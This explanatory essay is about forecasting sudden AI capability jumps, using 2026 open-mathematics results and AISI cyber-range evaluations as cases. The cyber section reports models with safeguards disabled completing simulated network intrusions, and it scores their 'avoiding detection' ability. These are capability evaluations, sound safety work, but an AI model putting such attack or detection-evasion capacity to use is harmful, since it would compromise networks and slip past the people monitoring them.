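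A new checker can produce a jump only if the model already gets some answers right. A forecaster can roughly estimate how often it does by having the current model attempt problems from the field and asking experts to grade a sample. If even a few attempts in a hundred are correct, a reliable checker that is inexpensive to run will probably bring a rapid gain.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics changed abruptly in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four, and mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025 combined. The successors here are new models, some of which companies were still using only internally. Progress was not smooth even when averaged over 100 problems.

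One likely reason is that these problems are less varied in difficulty than they seem. A problem gets onto such a list because mathematicians have failed to solve it for years, so many of the 100 may have been only slightly too hard for people. Once models passed that level, many of the problems would have become solvable at about the same time. A developer can also run one model on thousands of problems at once, which no mathematician can do.

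*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, which took an average of about three hours of computing each. OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. A success rate of 9% isn't enormous, and OpenAI got so many results partly because it tried so many problems.

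An earlier success rate would have given forecasters some warning that results might arrive by the hundred. backlist, a site that collects links, quotes a report from earlier in 2026 that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The site attributes this work to Google DeepMind. At the same rate, an attempt on 4,000 problems would produce about 100 results. The actual number was nearly four times that, and the two sets of problems weren't equally hard.

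This kind of estimate depends on companies reporting their failures. When OpenAI announced in the summer that it had solved ten long-standing problems for under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving. The estimate also depends heavily on which problems are chosen. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%.

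Success on typical open problems is a weaker guide to the most famous ones, but a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was known before the full proof. The hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. In October, OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. The full proof from Alpöge and Claude followed about six weeks later. A forecaster in October could have raised their estimate of the odds of a full proof soon, but the partial result gave no obvious way to tell how much work remained.

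The recent trend also helped predict what came next. As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been on Erdős's problems. On 13 September, in *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) described how AI had gone in three years from unreliable addition to resolving major open questions without help. Litt found it hard to imagine another year of such progress but expected it anyway, and progress over the next two months matched his expectation.

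Nobody could have predicted when the jump would come from the existence of a checker. Lean is more than a decade old, and only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. It would have been more useful to measure each new model's success rate on the same random sample of open problems, counting partial results separately.

### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, beat the institute's hardest range in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never beat it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated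 technical fault stopped its twelfth.

With so few runs, the change in ability could be smaller than it looks. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as about 20% even though it failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate could be as low as 80%. A rise from 20% to 80% would still be a large change between two released models. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI, which designed the test, had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

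Progress on an easier range had been more gradual. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, describes results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. GPT-5.5 also completed it three times. A forecaster could have seen from these scores that models were improving quickly at long attacks, but could not have predicted when they would beat a better-defended network.

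Tests of shorter tasks might have given a more specific warning. The security company Irregular compared the two generations of OpenAI models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Type of short task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at most of the parts, and in a long attack, a small improvement in per-step accuracy can greatly raise the chance of success. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 85% of the time, it completes the attack in 0.6% of attempts. At 94% per step it succeeds 14% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 72% of the time. A forecaster could have inferred from the scores that GPT-5.6 Sol might be a small improvement away from completing much longer attacks.

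Neither model was good at avoiding detection, but that hardly mattered, because nobody was defending AISI's network during the test. A forecaster who averaged all three scores would have underestimated the successor.

The arithmetic is only a rough guide because Irregular's tasks were not steps of AISI's range, and a model can often retry a step that fails. A setup error had also given the models extra access at the start. The most direct warning would have been how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in its failed runs and whether it kept getting stuck in the same place. A model that regularly stops at the last obstacle is probably much closer to success than one that never gets past the first, even though both score zero.

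The clearest public warning came in August, when OpenAI said early tests of Astra could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, one level above its rating for earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning came months before AISI published its results, but OpenAI was testing the successor itself, so the gain had already happened.
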